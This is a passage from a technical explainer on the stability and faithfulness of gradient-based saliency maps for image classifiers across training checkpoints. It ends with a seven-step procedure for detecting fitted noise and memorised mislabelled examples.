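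How much smoothing helps with fitted noise depends on the form the noise takes. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so smoothing leaves all of the irrelevant 92% in place, but it can nearly eliminate the slopes of thin spikes. For example, the activation function that Haas and colleagues modified contains a wave with frequency 100 and a maximum slope of 1.41. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 at the unit's input multiplies that slope by $e^{-(100 \times 0.03)^2/2} = 0.011$.

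It is often unclear which kind of noise an image network has. *SmoothGrad* acknowledges that the noise in gradient maps might reflect how the network actually classifies images, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that filtering high spatial frequencies out of gradient maps consistently improved their measured faithfulness, so at least some of the fine detail seems to carry little information about what drives the predictions.

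Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing (a smaller $\sigma$) to debug a particular model and more to study the phenomenon behind the data.

### Comparing maps only where the prediction is unchanged

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar keep only pairs with the same predicted class. When comparing checkpoints, this filter also avoids mistaking changed predictions for unstable explanations. Suppose the average correlation between the maps at two checkpoints is 0.9 where the prediction stayed the same and 0.2 where it changed. If 10% of predictions changed, they lower the overall average to 0.83.

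They also report the share of pairs that survive the filter, since a score based on a few unusually easy inputs may not represent the rest. The lowest survival rates are partly due to using networks without adapting them to the new datasets, such as keeping ImageNet's 1,000 output classes for CIFAR-10. The reported averages are also inconsistent, since those by dataset imply an overall rate of 35% and those by type of disturbance imply 13%. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about other models.

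The network's confidence can change greatly, for example from 0.99 to 0.4, even when the predicted class stays the same. The filter also removes mislabelled images when the network memorises them, because the predicted class changes at that point. For a frog labelled "truck", it switches from "frog" to "truck". To follow such an image throughout training, one can compute the gradient of the difference between the "truck" and "frog" logits at every checkpoint, whatever the network predicts.

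The Stability Suite's results also show why one similarity measure isn't enough. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had a rescaled rank correlation of 0.97 but a top-100 overlap of only 0.31. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 for structural similarity but 0.06 for overlap. Its rescaled rank correlation was 0.60, which corresponds to an ordinary Spearman correlation of only 0.21.

### A check for an over-trained model

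The following procedure combines these precautions.

1. Fix a probe set before training, with test examples, correctly labelled training examples and training examples known to have wrong labels. If no labelling errors are known, flip about 2% of the labels in a diagnostic run. With a fixed set, a change in the average map can't come from a change in the examples.

2. Compute the maps from logits, or from the difference between two fixed logits, with the same method and baseline every time. This avoids softmax saturation, which can make a changing map look constant. Keep the signs of the scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), some maps still looked similar after the researchers had randomised a network's upper layers, although the signed rank correlation had fallen to zero.

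3. Compare widely spaced checkpoints, such as epochs 100, 200, 400 and 800, because slow drift is almost invisible between consecutive epochs. Take the learning rate into account as well, since 900 epochs after a tenfold cut amount to only about 90 at the old rate.

4. Train several networks with different random seeds, and at least two on separate halves of the data. Different seeds expose the parts of a map that depend on chance in training. Separate halves also expose noise from particular labels, which networks trained on the same data can share.

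5. Use at least two similarity measures, for example cosine similarity and top-k overlap, on inputs whose prediction is unchanged, and report how many inputs that leaves. Rank correlation can miss a shortcut that already ranks first and keeps growing, while cosine similarity can overlook changes among thousands of faint scores.

6. Test faithfulness by masking the highest-ranked features and comparing the effect with that of masking the same number at random. Fill the gaps with plausible values so that the model isn't just reacting to strange inputs. This can catch a method whose maps are stable but uninformative.

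7. Report the results separately for clean, mislabelled and test examples. If 2% of the examples are mislabelled, with a drift of 0.5, and the rest have a drift of 0.01, the overall average is only 0.02 and the memorised examples disappear from view.

The linear example would pass most of this check. Only training two models on separate halves of the data would reveal the fitted noise, because their gradients would have a cosine similarity of about 0.12. Both models would still rank the useful feature first, so an analyst could safely report that feature and leave out the rest of the map.
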